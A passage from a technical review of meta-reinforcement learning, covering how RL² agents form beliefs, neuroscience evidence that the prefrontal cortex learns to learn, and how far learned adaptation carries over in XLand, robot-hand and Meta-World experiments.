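RL² also has a narrow layer but does not form a compact belief, so a narrow layer alone is not enough to produce one. With training on prediction, the compact belief appears only at the bottleneck, not throughout the memory. In the recurrent layer, on the two-armed bandit, the mismatch from ideal to network was about 11 for RL² and 21 for the predictive agent.

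### Where RL² fails to use what it finds

The oracle bandit is nearly the same as Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, but allows six pulls instead of five. RL² learned to pull the oracle arm first but did not consistently use the information. The predictive agent learned the best policy.

Wang and colleagues' RL² agent solved its version of the task, but it received each possible reward as a separate signal. The agent here receives the reward as a single number and has to tell 0.3 from 0.4. The failure therefore depends partly on how the reward is encoded.

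The predictive agent gets more direct feedback on how it reads that number. A reward of 0.3 identifies arm 3, so the agent should then predict 5 from that arm and 1 from arm 4. If its memory has misread the oracle, pulling either arm produces a prediction error. RL² has to learn the same connection from its effect on the total reward. This may explain the difference, but the penalty on the bottleneck also mattered. When Kuo and colleagues removed it, the output mismatch from ideal to network on this task rose from about 0.03 to 0.59. Training the memory with reinforcement learning as well as prediction brought no consistent improvement.

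The researchers also tested whether a better belief helps when the task changes. In the Tiger task, opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a hint that is correct 70 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on the version. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 91 per cent sure that it is safe. If the tiger stays put, the agent passes that threshold after two agreeing hints at 80 per cent accuracy (94 per cent certainty) or three at 70 per cent accuracy (93 per cent certainty). In the dynamic version, the tiger has a 10 per cent chance of changing doors at each step, so hints become less reliable as they age.

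Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the dynamic version with 70 per cent accuracy and tested them at 80 per cent without further training. RL² had an average return of −25.56, while the predictive agent had a near-optimal average of −15.94. They attribute the gap to the predictive agent's better representation. However, RL² had already fallen short of the optimum on the training version, so at least part of the gap may come from a weaker policy rather than poorer transfer.

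In a second test, agents trained first on oracle bandits whose best arm was among the first five, then on bandits whose best arm was among the other five. The predictive agent adapted faster than RL². This comparison has the same weakness, because RL² already had trouble with the oracle bandit.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) builds the separation into the network. Its policy reads two quantities computed from the hidden state, one for the agent's estimate and one for its uncertainty, rather than the raw hidden state. This makes the memory easier to inspect, but the quantity labeled "uncertainty" may not match an ideal reasoner's uncertainty. The simulation test could check this on tasks with a known solution.

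### The hidden state after the agent has adapted

Researchers can also follow how the hidden state moves, rather than compare it with an ideal belief. Li, Wu and colleagues did this in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, with agents trained on mazes and on video games with automatically generated levels. They used several types of recurrent network and two outer algorithms. The agents kept their memory between episodes, as in RL², but the training objective for the maze agents counted only the length of their path in the final episode.

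Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state followed the same closed loop in every episode, even though nothing reset it between episodes. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state, it usually returned to the loop quickly, but it took much longer in two games with many moving characters, where the agent's inputs repeat less regularly.

A loop is not very surprising, since an agent that repeats a route receives the same inputs each time. If each step also multiplies the distance between two nearby hidden states by at most λ, where λ is below 1, a route of T steps multiplies it by at most λᵀ. With λ = 0.9 and 20 steps, at most about 12 per cent of the distance remains. Nearby states therefore converge on the same loop. In the untrained networks that Li and colleagues tested, nearby states moved apart instead.

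The loops also store information. The researchers started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the same recorded observations each time. The network settled into many different loops, and only some of them produced the actions that went with those observations. The loops for similar routes were also similar.

Li and colleagues tested whether the agent uses this information. They identified the directions in the hidden state that best matched the shape of the route. They then gave an agent an adapted agent's values in those directions and randomised everything else. The agent skipped exploration and took the best route at once, and the most common time to settle on it fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they randomised only those directions and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared.

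This is stronger evidence than decoding because changing the activations changed the behaviour. However, the information is about the route the agent has found rather than the probabilities of different mazes. The route may be all an agent needs once it has finished exploring. Li and colleagues do not explain how rewards move the hidden state from its starting point to the right loop, which is when the learning happens.

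### Does the learning resemble a textbook algorithm?

In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) used behavioral tests to study how trained LSTM networks, called meta-learners, learn a task while their weights are frozen. The experiments compared them to ordinary networks that learn one task by changing their weights. To see what a meta-learner had learned partway through a task, Rabinowitz copied it in its current state and tested the copies on a range of inputs.

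The reinforcement-learning experiment used a bandit with five contexts and five actions. The agent could see which context it was in, and each context had a different correct action. The correct action gave a reward 80 per cent of the time, and each of the others did so 20 per cent of the time.

An ordinary policy gradient learner took about 400 times as many steps to learn its fifth context as its first. Learning the right action in one context made that action more likely in the others, so the learner rarely tried the actions those contexts required. With a separate network for each context, the ratio was about 2.

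The ratio was 4.3 for the meta-learner, close to the 3.9 with a separate network for each context, so learning about one context hardly interfered with learning about another. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows the contexts are independent would show no interference.

Two experiments that gave the learners correct answers instead of rewards had similar results. In the first, the task was to learn a linear function of several inputs. Ordinary networks learned the strongest patterns first and took about 9 times as long to learn a pattern 50 times weaker, while the meta-learner took only 1.05 times as long. In the second, the task was to learn a curve made of five waves. Ordinary networks took 6.4 times as long to learn the fastest wave as the slowest, while the meta-learner took 1.5 times as long. In both experiments, ideal Bayesian inference also learned all the parts together.

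The type of network does not explain the difference, because ordinary LSTMs trained on a single function showed the same staggered learning as other ordinary networks. The inner algorithm in these experiments is therefore not just a faster version of the gradient method that produced it.

The meta-learner also had something like a prior. After training on curves that contained only the three fastest waves, it did not fit the two slower ones at all, just as an ideal Bayesian agent would ignore waves it considered impossible. This supports the view that the network interprets new data in terms of the tasks it was trained on, but it does not show how the network computes this.

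Alver and Precup suggest that their belief account explains why Wang and colleagues' agent seemed to plan in the two-step task. They argue that a network can't work out which task it faces without modeling how actions lead to states and rewards. Ji-An and colleagues' later analysis is consistent with a weaker version of this account, in which the agent tracks which state is better but doesn't plan ahead.

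None of these analyses found a familiar algorithm in the activations, such as a table of values with a Rescorla–Wagner update or an exploration bonus like UCB's. Searching for one is also hard. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many tools for studying hidden states come from language processing and are poorly suited to relating an agent's memory to its environment and actions. The best-supported description so far is that trained networks track the statistics their tasks require, and often details that an ideal agent would discard.

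## Does the brain learn to learn in the same way?

Harlow's monkeys needed long practice before they could pick the right object after a single try. In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* that the brain acquires such abilities much as an RL² agent does. They suggested that the chemical messenger dopamine slowly tunes connections in and around the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, and that the tuned network then learns new tasks quickly through its activity.

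The older account gives dopamine a simpler role. Dopamine neurons fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. Neuroscientists interpret this as a reward prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the reward the animal expects from state s onwards and s′ is the next state. The dopamine signal changes synapses, the connections between neurons, in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. An action that led to a better result than expected becomes more likely in the same situation. This is model-free learning through changes in connections, like the outer algorithm of RL².

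### What the older account leaves unexplained

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, as if this region ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm of its own. If dopamine and the striatum already run one, it is unclear why the brain should need a second. Some researchers have suggested that dopamine handles model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning.

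However, dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of how a task works. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues trained monkeys to look at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave juice, and the rewarded side switched from time to time without warning. Once a monkey found that one target's reward had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other target too. In the simple account, a target's value changes only after the monkey tries that target again.

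People show a similar effect in the two-step task. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw and colleagues found prediction errors in the human striatum that tracked those of a model-based algorithm.

### Three premises

Wang and colleagues start from three assumptions, each of which earlier researchers had already made:

- The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and the thalamus that connect to it. This network receives perceptions, recent actions and recent rewards, and its outputs are actions and an estimate of value.
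- Model-free reinforcement learning adjusts the network's synapses, with dopamine carrying the prediction error.
- The animal faces a series of related tasks rather than a single one.

Their new claim is that these conditions together produce meta-learning in the brain, where dopamine-driven learning is the outer algorithm and prefrontal activity carries out the inner one.

This could also explain the puzzling dopamine signals. The expected reward V in the prediction error comes from the prefrontal network, so anything the network has inferred about the task affects the error.

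To test the proposal, the researchers trained the kind of network they had used in 2016 on six tasks from animal and human experiments, then froze its weights. They looked for the broad patterns seen in those experiments and did not tune the network to fit the data.

### Choices and values in the prefrontal cortex

In the first simulation, the agent chooses between two targets, and a target becomes more likely to pay the longer the agent ignores it. A target with base probability p₀ that the agent has ignored for n trials pays with probability

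1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹.

With base reward probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the poorer target's chance of reward rises to 0.41 after going unchosen for four trials, so it is worth choosing occasionally. Monkeys in such tasks divide their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each target yields. Tsutsui and colleagues recorded prefrontal neurons in monkeys and found some that encoded the last choice, the last reward, the combination of the two, or the current value of the options.

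The trained network also matched its choices to the yields, even for base probabilities left out of training. Its units encoded the same variables as the monkeys' neurons.

The simulation shows that one network with fixed weights can produce both the behaviour and this kind of activity, but it is weak evidence about the monkeys' algorithm. The network receives its last action and reward as inputs, so its units would be expected to encode them. Any system that solves the task from memory also needs some record of which option is better. The measures differ too, since the monkey data give the proportion of neurons that encode each variable and the model data give the strength of correlation across units.

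### Dopamine signals that reflect inference

The third simulation used Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' task. Suppose a target on the good side is worth 1 and a target on the other side is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, the network predicts 0.5 before the target appears. If left is the good side, a left target produces a prediction error of +0.5 and a right target produces −0.5. The sides then switch, and the agent gets no reward on the left. A network that has learned the task's structure infers that right is now the good side, so the next right target produces +0.5. A learner that stores a separate value for each target would still produce −0.5, because it has not yet received a reward on the right.

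The trained network's errors reversed in this way, as the monkeys' dopamine responses did. But the dopamine responses changed less after an inference than after direct experience, a difference the model did not show. Wang and colleagues point out that recordings from the lateral habenula, a region that influences dopamine neurons, matched the model more closely, though they came from different animals.

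The simulation shows that model-free training can produce prediction errors that reflect inferred values. Monkeys may acquire these values differently, since any brain region that infers which side is good could supply the same value estimate.

On the two-step task, the model's prediction errors correlated strongly with those of a model-based learner (r² = 0.89) and hardly at all with the part specific to a model-free learner. Its choices were also purely model-based, unlike those of the people in the 2011 study.

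### Dopamine as information

The sixth simulation concerns an experiment in which Stopper and colleagues directly changed dopamine activity in rats. The rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. Suppressing dopamine when the large reward arrived made the rats choose the second lever less often, and triggering dopamine when the large reward did not arrive made them choose it more often.

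The older account attributes both shifts to changes in synapses. Wang and colleagues gave part of their network the prediction error as an input, in place of the reward. Raising or lowering this input shifted the network's choices in the same directions as the rats', even though its weights were frozen. Dopamine might therefore have two functions, slowly training the network and carrying information about the latest reward to it. Both explanations predict the rats' behaviour, so the experiment does not favour either.

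### Blocking plasticity and silencing activity

A better test is to interfere with synaptic change and with activity separately. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, did this in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. The mice licked one of two spouts for water, and the spouts' reward probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over days of training, the mice relied increasingly on recent rewards when choosing a spout.

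The researchers blocked synaptic change by giving orbitofrontal neurons a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. The inhibitor leaves existing connections as they are. Five mice received the light after every choice for 30 sessions, while five control mice received the same light without the inhibitor. The groups performed alike for the first five days. After that, the mice with blocked plasticity fell behind and were still behind in the last ten sessions.

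In a second experiment, the researchers trained five mice to expert level and then blocked plasticity in every other session. Blocking it had no detectable effect on the mice's choices, which still adjusted to recent rewards from trial to trial.

Silencing the experts' orbitofrontal cortex had the opposite result. In about 13 per cent of trials, the researchers used light to shut it down between one choice and the next. In those trials the mice largely stopped using recent rewards and relied instead on a habitual preference for one side.

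| Intervention in the orbitofrontal cortex | Learning over many sessions | Experts' choices from trial to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking CaMKII-dependent plasticity | slower | no detectable change |
| Silencing activity | not tested | much less use of recent rewards |

The proposal predicts this pattern, and the pattern is much stronger evidence for it than a similarity between recordings and a model. However, Hattori and colleagues note that other forms of plasticity, which the inhibitor does not block, could contribute to the fast learning. They also did not manipulate dopamine, so the experiment does not identify the signal that drives the slow learning.

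The mice's use of past rewards also largely returned on the trials after the silencing. If the orbitofrontal cortex had stored the reward history only in its own ongoing activity, silencing should have erased it, much as resetting the hidden state does in RL². Either some activity survived, or other regions also store the history. Hattori and colleagues think other regions help maintain values.

The role of the orbitofrontal cortex is also in dispute. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) concluded from work on rats that its value representations drive learning, not choice. Devitt reports in *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed* that Christine Constantinople's group found that trained rats could no longer distinguish hidden states when this region was disrupted, which suggests that it helps to infer the state of the task.

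### Watching the learning rule change

If slow learning shapes a fast learning rule, prefrontal activity should respond differently to the same reward after training. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) observed such a change in four rats. The rats looked for food in a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. While a rat stayed in one patch, its chance of a reward there fell with repeated visits, but the chance recovered when the rat moved to another patch.

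The researchers recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex and decoded a signal for how attractive it was to leave the current patch. On the first day with this rule, the signal fell after a reward, as expected in an animal that simply repeats rewarded actions. By days five to seven, it rose even after a reward, and the rats more often left a patch immediately after being fed. In three of the four rats, the signal also dropped sharply on entering a new patch, before the rat knew whether there was food.

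The rats had changed how they learned from rewards, and their prefrontal activity had also changed. Sun and colleagues did not examine synapses, so their results are consistent with slow synaptic tuning but do not demonstrate it.

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, studied what carries over between tasks. Three macaques learned which button to press for new pictures, and generally learned later pairs of pictures faster than the first. In the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, the activity patterns for the two decisions stayed much the same across pairs and were nearly independent of the patterns for the pictures. A monkey could therefore keep its decision patterns and learn only which picture goes with which decision. The recordings do not show whether it stores that link in activity or in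 synapses. The monkeys took longer to reverse a familiar pair than to learn a new one, so the reused knowledge could also slow learning.

### Similar activity from different training

A resemblance between a trained network and a brain does not show how the brain was trained. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) compared the prefrontal activity of two monkeys with the activity of 40 recurrent networks. The task was to notice when the better of two options, which was rewarded 70 per cent of the time, became the worse one. The researchers trained the networks to imitate target choices based on a Bayesian model, rather than to learn from reward through an outer reinforcement-learning algorithm.

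In both the monkeys and the networks, a signal for the probability of a reversal rose over successive trials, peaked when the animal or network switched its choice, and then fell. The signal rose after unrewarded trials and fell after rewarded ones. Kim and colleagues note that an earlier network, trained by reinforcement learning, had shown a similar gradual shift. The task may therefore produce this activity, whatever the training method.

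When newer models match recorded brain activity, the match also cannot show that dopamine trained the animals' networks. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, for example, extends the prefrontal proposal to mental actions and reproduces activity recorded in macaques.

### Other explanations of the dopamine data

Dopamine signals that reflect inference do not require meta-learning either. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* reports that dopamine responses in mice did not rise steadily with the size of an ambiguous reward. A model that computes prediction errors from the animal's beliefs about hidden states fits this pattern. For the two-step data, Daw and colleagues suggested that a separate model-based system might supply the values that the model-free system learns from.

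In these models, the brain can already make the inference. Wang and colleagues propose how it could learn to do so, which makes the explanations partly compatible.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, offer a closer competing account. They trained mice on a two-step task in which one of two reward ports was usually better. As in the monkeys, a reward at one port lowered the dopamine response to the other port on the next trial. Rewards also strongly affected the next choice.

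The researchers then activated dopamine neurons in some trials. Activating them just after the mouse's first choice made it more likely to repeat that choice. Activating them at the outcome, when natural dopamine responses were largest, had no effect on the next choice, and neither did inhibiting them. The same interventions affected behaviour in simpler tests, so a failure of the method does not explain the lack of an effect.

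This is evidence against the idea that dopamine itself carries reward information to the fast learner, at least in this task. It does not contradict the main version of the prefrontal proposal, in which the network can get this information from other signals, such as the reward's taste.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their findings with a model that also learns quickly through its activity while its weights stay fixed. Its recurrent "cortex" is trained to predict the next observation, like Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent, and only its "basal ganglia" learn from dopamine. Activating dopamine at the outcome strengthens the action at the reward port, which does not help the model choose between left and right at the start of the next trial.

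### The missing anatomy

The 2018 model treats the prefrontal cortex, striatum and thalamus as a single, fully connected LSTM. In the brain, these regions form several loops, and prefrontal areas differ in their cells and connections. Many researchers think the striatum controls which information enters the prefrontal cortex and that dopamine trains this control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and call for more detailed models.

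They reply that the effect depends on recurrence rather than on the particular gates of an LSTM. Hattori and colleagues' model supports this point, because it used plain recurrent units and still learned to adjust its choices with fixed weights. Unlike the mice, however, the model learned to alternate between spouts to collect rewards that had accumulated at the neglected one.

Other models represent the cortex and the basal ganglia separately. Márton, Schultz and Averbeck (*Learning to select actions shapes recurrent dynamics in the corticostriatal system*, 2020) gave their network a distinct striatal part and compared its activity with recordings from the cortex and striatum of monkeys. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also gave the cortex and the basal ganglia different learning rules in their model.

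Disrupting brief dopamine signals during initial training while recording prefrontal activity could distinguish that model from the 2018 proposal. Wang and colleagues predict that the disruption should hinder the development of model-based behaviour. In the competing model, choices would also suffer, because the basal ganglia need dopamine to learn, but the cortex should still learn to track which port is better. The recordings would therefore help show whether dopamine trains the cortex to infer which port is better or only trains the basal ganglia to use that inference.

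## How far does the learned algorithm carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Hattori and colleagues' mice practised choosing between two water spouts, and as experts they still chose between two water spouts. Most of the trained networks also faced test tasks of the kind they had practised. A task can be unfamiliar to an agent in several ways:

- It is new but comes from the training distribution, such as a bandit with reward probabilities that the agent has not met before.
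- It lies outside the training distribution. Wang and colleagues' agents faced such tasks when they trained on correlated arms and then played independent ones, and so did Kuo and colleagues' agents when the hints in the Tiger task became more accurate.
- It lasts longer than the tasks in training. Duan and colleagues' maze agent trained on two episodes per maze and then played five.

The argument that RL² trains agents toward Bayes-optimal behaviour applies only to new tasks drawn from the training distribution and played for the same length as in training. Only experiments can show how an agent behaves on other tasks or over other lengths.

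An agent that scores 0.6 on both its first and tenth attempts at an unfamiliar task shows zero-shot generalisation, meaning that its policy already suited the task. An agent that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 shows few-shot adaptation, meaning that it improved within the task. Both have the same score on the tenth attempt, so distinguishing them requires comparing their scores across all ten attempts.

### A robot hand with varying physics

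In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to solve a Rubik's Cube with a hand from the Shadow Robot Company, then looked for learning within an episode. An ordinary solver program worked out the solution, and an LSTM network controlled the fingers. The network trained only in simulation. Because no simulator reproduces a real hand exactly, the training program varied the physics, starting with a single environment and widening the ranges as the network improved. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's width between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres.

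Each setting of the physics is a task in the RL² sense, though the goal is always the same. If the network learns within a task, it should handle the cube faster as it gathers experience. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube up to 50 times. The first flip took longest, and the average time per flip soon settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. The average includes only trials that reached all 50 flips. If it had included the others, trials with difficult physics would have dropped out, and the average would have improved even for a network that learned nothing.

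The researchers also interfered after the 10th and 30th flips.

| Interference | Effect on the following flips |
|---|---|
| Erasing the hidden state, same physics | much slower at first, then faster again; almost no extra failures |
| Changing the physics, same hidden state | slower at first, then faster again; more failures than after erasing the hidden state |
| Disabling a random joint | many more failures, then gradually fewer |

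Erasing the hidden state gives the clearest evidence because it removes the network's memory without changing the hand or cube. The resulting slowdown was smaller than the one at the start of a trial, because the cube was already well positioned in the hand. Part of the early improvement therefore comes from a better grip rather than from knowledge of the physics. The extra failures after a change of physics are consistent with a network that still acts on outdated estimates.

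When a joint was disabled midway through a trial, the network never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the hidden state may have "locked in" some information, or that the network had less experience with the broken joint. If joints never broke midway in training, we should expect some locking in, because an ideal reasoner who is sure that hands don't change has no reason to keep checking.

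Decoders could also predict from the hidden state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with accuracy rising from near chance to over 80 per cent within seconds. Successful decoding alone proves little, as the untrained networks in Mikulik and colleagues' study showed. On a simpler task with a plain block, accuracy increased from 68 to 83 per cent as the range of training environments widened, but the networks trained on wider ranges had also trained for longer.

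Here the network learns how the hand and cube move, a process engineers call system identification. This is narrower than learning from rewards what to do.

The real hand was outside the training distribution. A full scramble takes 43 successful flips and rotations. With a cube that had built-in sensors, the best network averaged 26.8 and completed the scramble in two of ten attempts. A network trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 1.8. Wider training clearly helped, but the network could have coped with the new hand by using a cautious grip that suits many hands, rather than by learning about this one during the attempt. The memory experiments took place in simulation, so they don't show how much the network learned on the real hand.

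### First attempts in XLand

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated 3D world with automatically generated landscapes and games. Each player in a game has a goal, such as getting a purple sphere near a black pyramid, and receives a reward of 1 for every step at which the goal is met. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on about 700,000 games and tested them on others. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, though this is a low standard because one successful step out of 900 is enough. The agent also played hide and seek and capture the flag, which were not in its training.

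The agent has a recurrent memory, but it receives a description of its goal instead of its rewards. It therefore doesn't have to learn what counts as success, and this is not RL² in the strict sense. In one test, it had to place a purple cube near both a black and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute until it happened to line them up with the purple cube in the middle, then stopped. In another, it had to reach a higher floor in a world without ramps, a kind of world that could not occur in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up.

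In both cases, the agent searches until it recognises success, but neither case shows that it would go straight to the solution next time. The main tests also measure a single attempt, so they are evidence of zero-shot generalisation rather than adaptation.

The choice of training tasks strongly affected the agent's performance on test tasks. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training program kept only those where the agent rarely scored high but reliably did better than random play. Without this filter, the agent's score at the 10th percentile of test tasks fell by about 65 per cent.

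### Learning between attempts: the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's next XLand agent did receive its rewards and had several attempts at each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules to XLand about how objects combine. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close, while another pair might disappear. The agent often could not see these rules, so if it had to hold an object that did not exist yet, it had to experiment. A wrong combination could make the goal unreachable until the next attempt.

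The idea came partly from Alchemy, an earlier environment in which an agent has to discover the rules of an invented chemistry. According to Bauer and colleagues, a meta-reinforcement learning agent with a small transformer did only marginally better there than a random heuristic. Alchemy draws new rules from the same distribution in training and testing, so the method can fail even when the distribution is familiar.

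DeepMind's new agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), was RL² on a much larger scale. It had one to six attempts at each training task, with 10 to 40 seconds per attempt, and kept its memory between attempts. Its inputs included its last action, its last reward and information about the number of attempts. Its memory was a transformer, which keeps activations from many earlier steps and weighs them by relevance at each new step, whereas a recurrent network compresses the past into one hidden state. AdA's network had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

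The training program again selected the tasks. It estimated the agent's regret on the last attempt at each task and kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates. High regret on the last attempt means that the agent could still do better after it has had time to adapt.

Bauer and colleagues tested the frozen network on 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. They gave the agent a fixed number of attempts and scored only the last one, so it could explore in the earlier ones without lowering its score. With a single attempt, it did as well as an agent that had trained only on single attempts. With more attempts, its score improved on over 80 per cent of the tasks, and the largest gain came from the second attempt. This improvement across attempts distinguishes adaptation from generalisation. In one task with hidden rules, the agent tried out combinations in the early attempts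 and later collected the right objects directly. With eight attempts, its final score came close to that of an agent whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks.

### Comparison with people

A hundred people played 30 hand-designed tasks after practising on 23 others. Each player saw a given task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts at it, because a person's memory can't be reset. Median scores rose with more attempts for both people and AdA, and AdA's rose at least as steeply.

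The rates of improvement are more informative than the scores themselves, because the people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The comparison also covers only how fast AdA and the people learned within a task. AdA had first needed billions of steps in XLand, and the people already had a lifetime of other experience.

The hand-designed tasks use the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks, so they are only moderately unfamiliar. AdA failed at one task that people could solve, which requires using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. People failed at some tasks that probably required very precise control.

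The researchers also tested AdA with demonstrations, which it had never encountered in training. During the first attempt, another agent that knew the task controlled AdA's body while AdA received the observations. AdA then scored higher than it did without a demonstration at every number of attempts, though it did not match the demonstration itself. Its inner algorithm can therefore use evidence from actions that its own policy did not choose, though not perfectly.

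### The effects of scale and task selection

Bauer and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. A purely recurrent network of the same total size did not adapt successfully, but adding an attention mechanism, which lets the network look up stored activations, made up most of the difference. Agents trained on random tasks scored much lower than agents trained on tasks chosen by either of two selection methods.

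Larger transformers and those with a longer memory did better, especially when they had more attempts. But size helped only when the network also learned, during the first four billion steps, to match the action probabilities of a smaller network that had already been trained. Without this, a transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million.

Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion raised scores on new tasks, and raised them more for the larger of two networks. The gain was clearest at the 20th percentile of scores, where the agent was weakest. The figure of 25 billion somewhat overstates the variety, because the tasks are combinations of 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. Each comparison is also based on a single training run, though the researchers report little variation between runs.

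### More attempts than in training

AdA trained with at most 6 attempts per task. It kept improving when given 8 or 13 attempts, but stopped improving after that. One reason to expect a limit is that no reward in training depended on how its memory worked after the sixth attempt.

When the researchers raised the maximum number of attempts in training to 24 and extended the memory to match, the agent adapted over more than 30 minutes of play. More attempts in training helped even with the original memory length, but a longer memory without more attempts did not help, because the network had not learned to use it.

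The inner algorithm worked for about twice as long as it had in training. Hand-designed algorithms such as UCB have no such limit, and their estimates keep improving as long as the bandit stays the same.

### New kinds of task in Meta-World

XLand's test tasks recombine familiar parts, whereas the benchmark *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) holds back whole kinds of task. It has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pulling a lever. In the ML1 setting, the agent practises a single task with 50 positions of the object and goal, and is then tested on 50 new positions. In ML10 and ML45, it practises 10 or 45 tasks and is then tested on five different ones.

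The methods of the time did poorly on ML45's five new tasks. Because Melo considered ML45 so difficult, *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) tests on the 45 training tasks instead.

Some published results are also not comparable with each other. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that new reward functions had replaced Meta-World's original ones without documentation. In one task, the original reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one never exceeds 10. This change matters particularly for RL², which uses the reward as an input to the network as well as the training signal.

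McLean and colleagues therefore reran RL² and MAML with both the original and the new rewards, giving each agent ten episodes to adapt before measuring its success. RL² did much worse with the original rewards, probably because their large values entered the network unscaled. With the new rewards, they found no statistically significant difference between RL² and MAML. Older comparisons may have underrated RL², but both methods still had only modest success on the new tasks. The number of training tasks made almost no difference for MAML.

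*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports a MAML agent's success rates by task. The agent succeeded in 21.0 per cent of attempts on the training tasks and 13.2 per cent on the new ones.

| New task | Success | Closest training task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42% | open a door | 80% |
| Sweep an object into a target | 20% | sweep an object | 25% |
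| Open a drawer | 4% | close a drawer | 55% |
| Place an object on a shelf | 0% | – | – |
| Pull a lever | 0% | – | – |

Nearly all of the success comes from two tasks that resemble training tasks, and even a close resemblance does not always help, as with the drawers. The low average on the training tasks may also limit transfer, because an agent has little to transfer from tasks it has not mastered. When inserting a peg, for example, it succeeded in only 5 per cent of attempts.

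Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the difficulty to the assumption that tasks differ by smooth changes in a few quantities. This assumption fits tasks that differ only in the position of a goal, but not tasks that involve different objects, such as a door and a lever. Their method infers the task from states and rewards but ignores actions, so that its estimate depends less on the current policy. On ML10, it adapted faster than the other task-inference methods they tested.

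*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result, with over 50 per cent success on the new tasks of ML10 and ML45, far above RL². Its agent receives the same inputs as an RL² agent, but its memory is a small model whose weights change by gradient steps during the task, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The agent also stores a summary of each episode.

In one control experiment, they switched off the gradient steps in the memory and success on ML10 hardly changed, which makes the result harder to interpret as learning. The standard versions of ML10 and ML45 hide the goal, but in theirs the agent can see where it is, so it mainly has to recognise which kind of task it faces. The 50 per cent result is therefore good evidence of generalisation to new kinds of task, but weak evidence that the agent learned them by trial and error. It is also not directly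 comparable with McLean and colleagues' results.

The memory updates mattered when the agent had to find the goal itself. On an ML1 task of pushing an object to a hidden goal, the full agent did much better in the first test episode than the version without updates, which had not caught up after 25 episodes. But ML1 tests only new positions in a familiar task. Najar and colleagues also ran the other methods with their default settings, which weakens the comparison with RL² because Ni and colleagues had found that recurrent agents depend heavily on such choices.

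### No guarantee of improvement

If an RL² agent fails at an unfamiliar task, more experience may not help. For example, an agent trained on the T-shaped maze, where the prize is always on the left or the right, could be placed in a new maze where the prize is behind the starting point. The agent would find both sides empty, which never happened in training. It might then search elsewhere, or it might keep checking left and right forever.

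An agent that keeps updating its weights with a policy gradient method can still learn to turn back. As long as it occasionally does so at the start, it will sometimes find the prize, and each success makes turning back more likely. Researchers call a meta-learning method consistent if, with enough experience, it can adapt to any task, whatever tasks it trained on. MAML, which still uses gradient descent on a new task, can have this property, but RL² does not.

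The guarantee holds only if the agent explores enough and gradient descent doesn't stop at a policy that is only better than its close neighbours. Even then, learning may be slow. If the starting policy turns back once in 1,000 attempts, the agent will need about 1,000 attempts on average to find the prize for the first time. Until then, every reward is zero, so the plain policy gradient doesn't change the policy.

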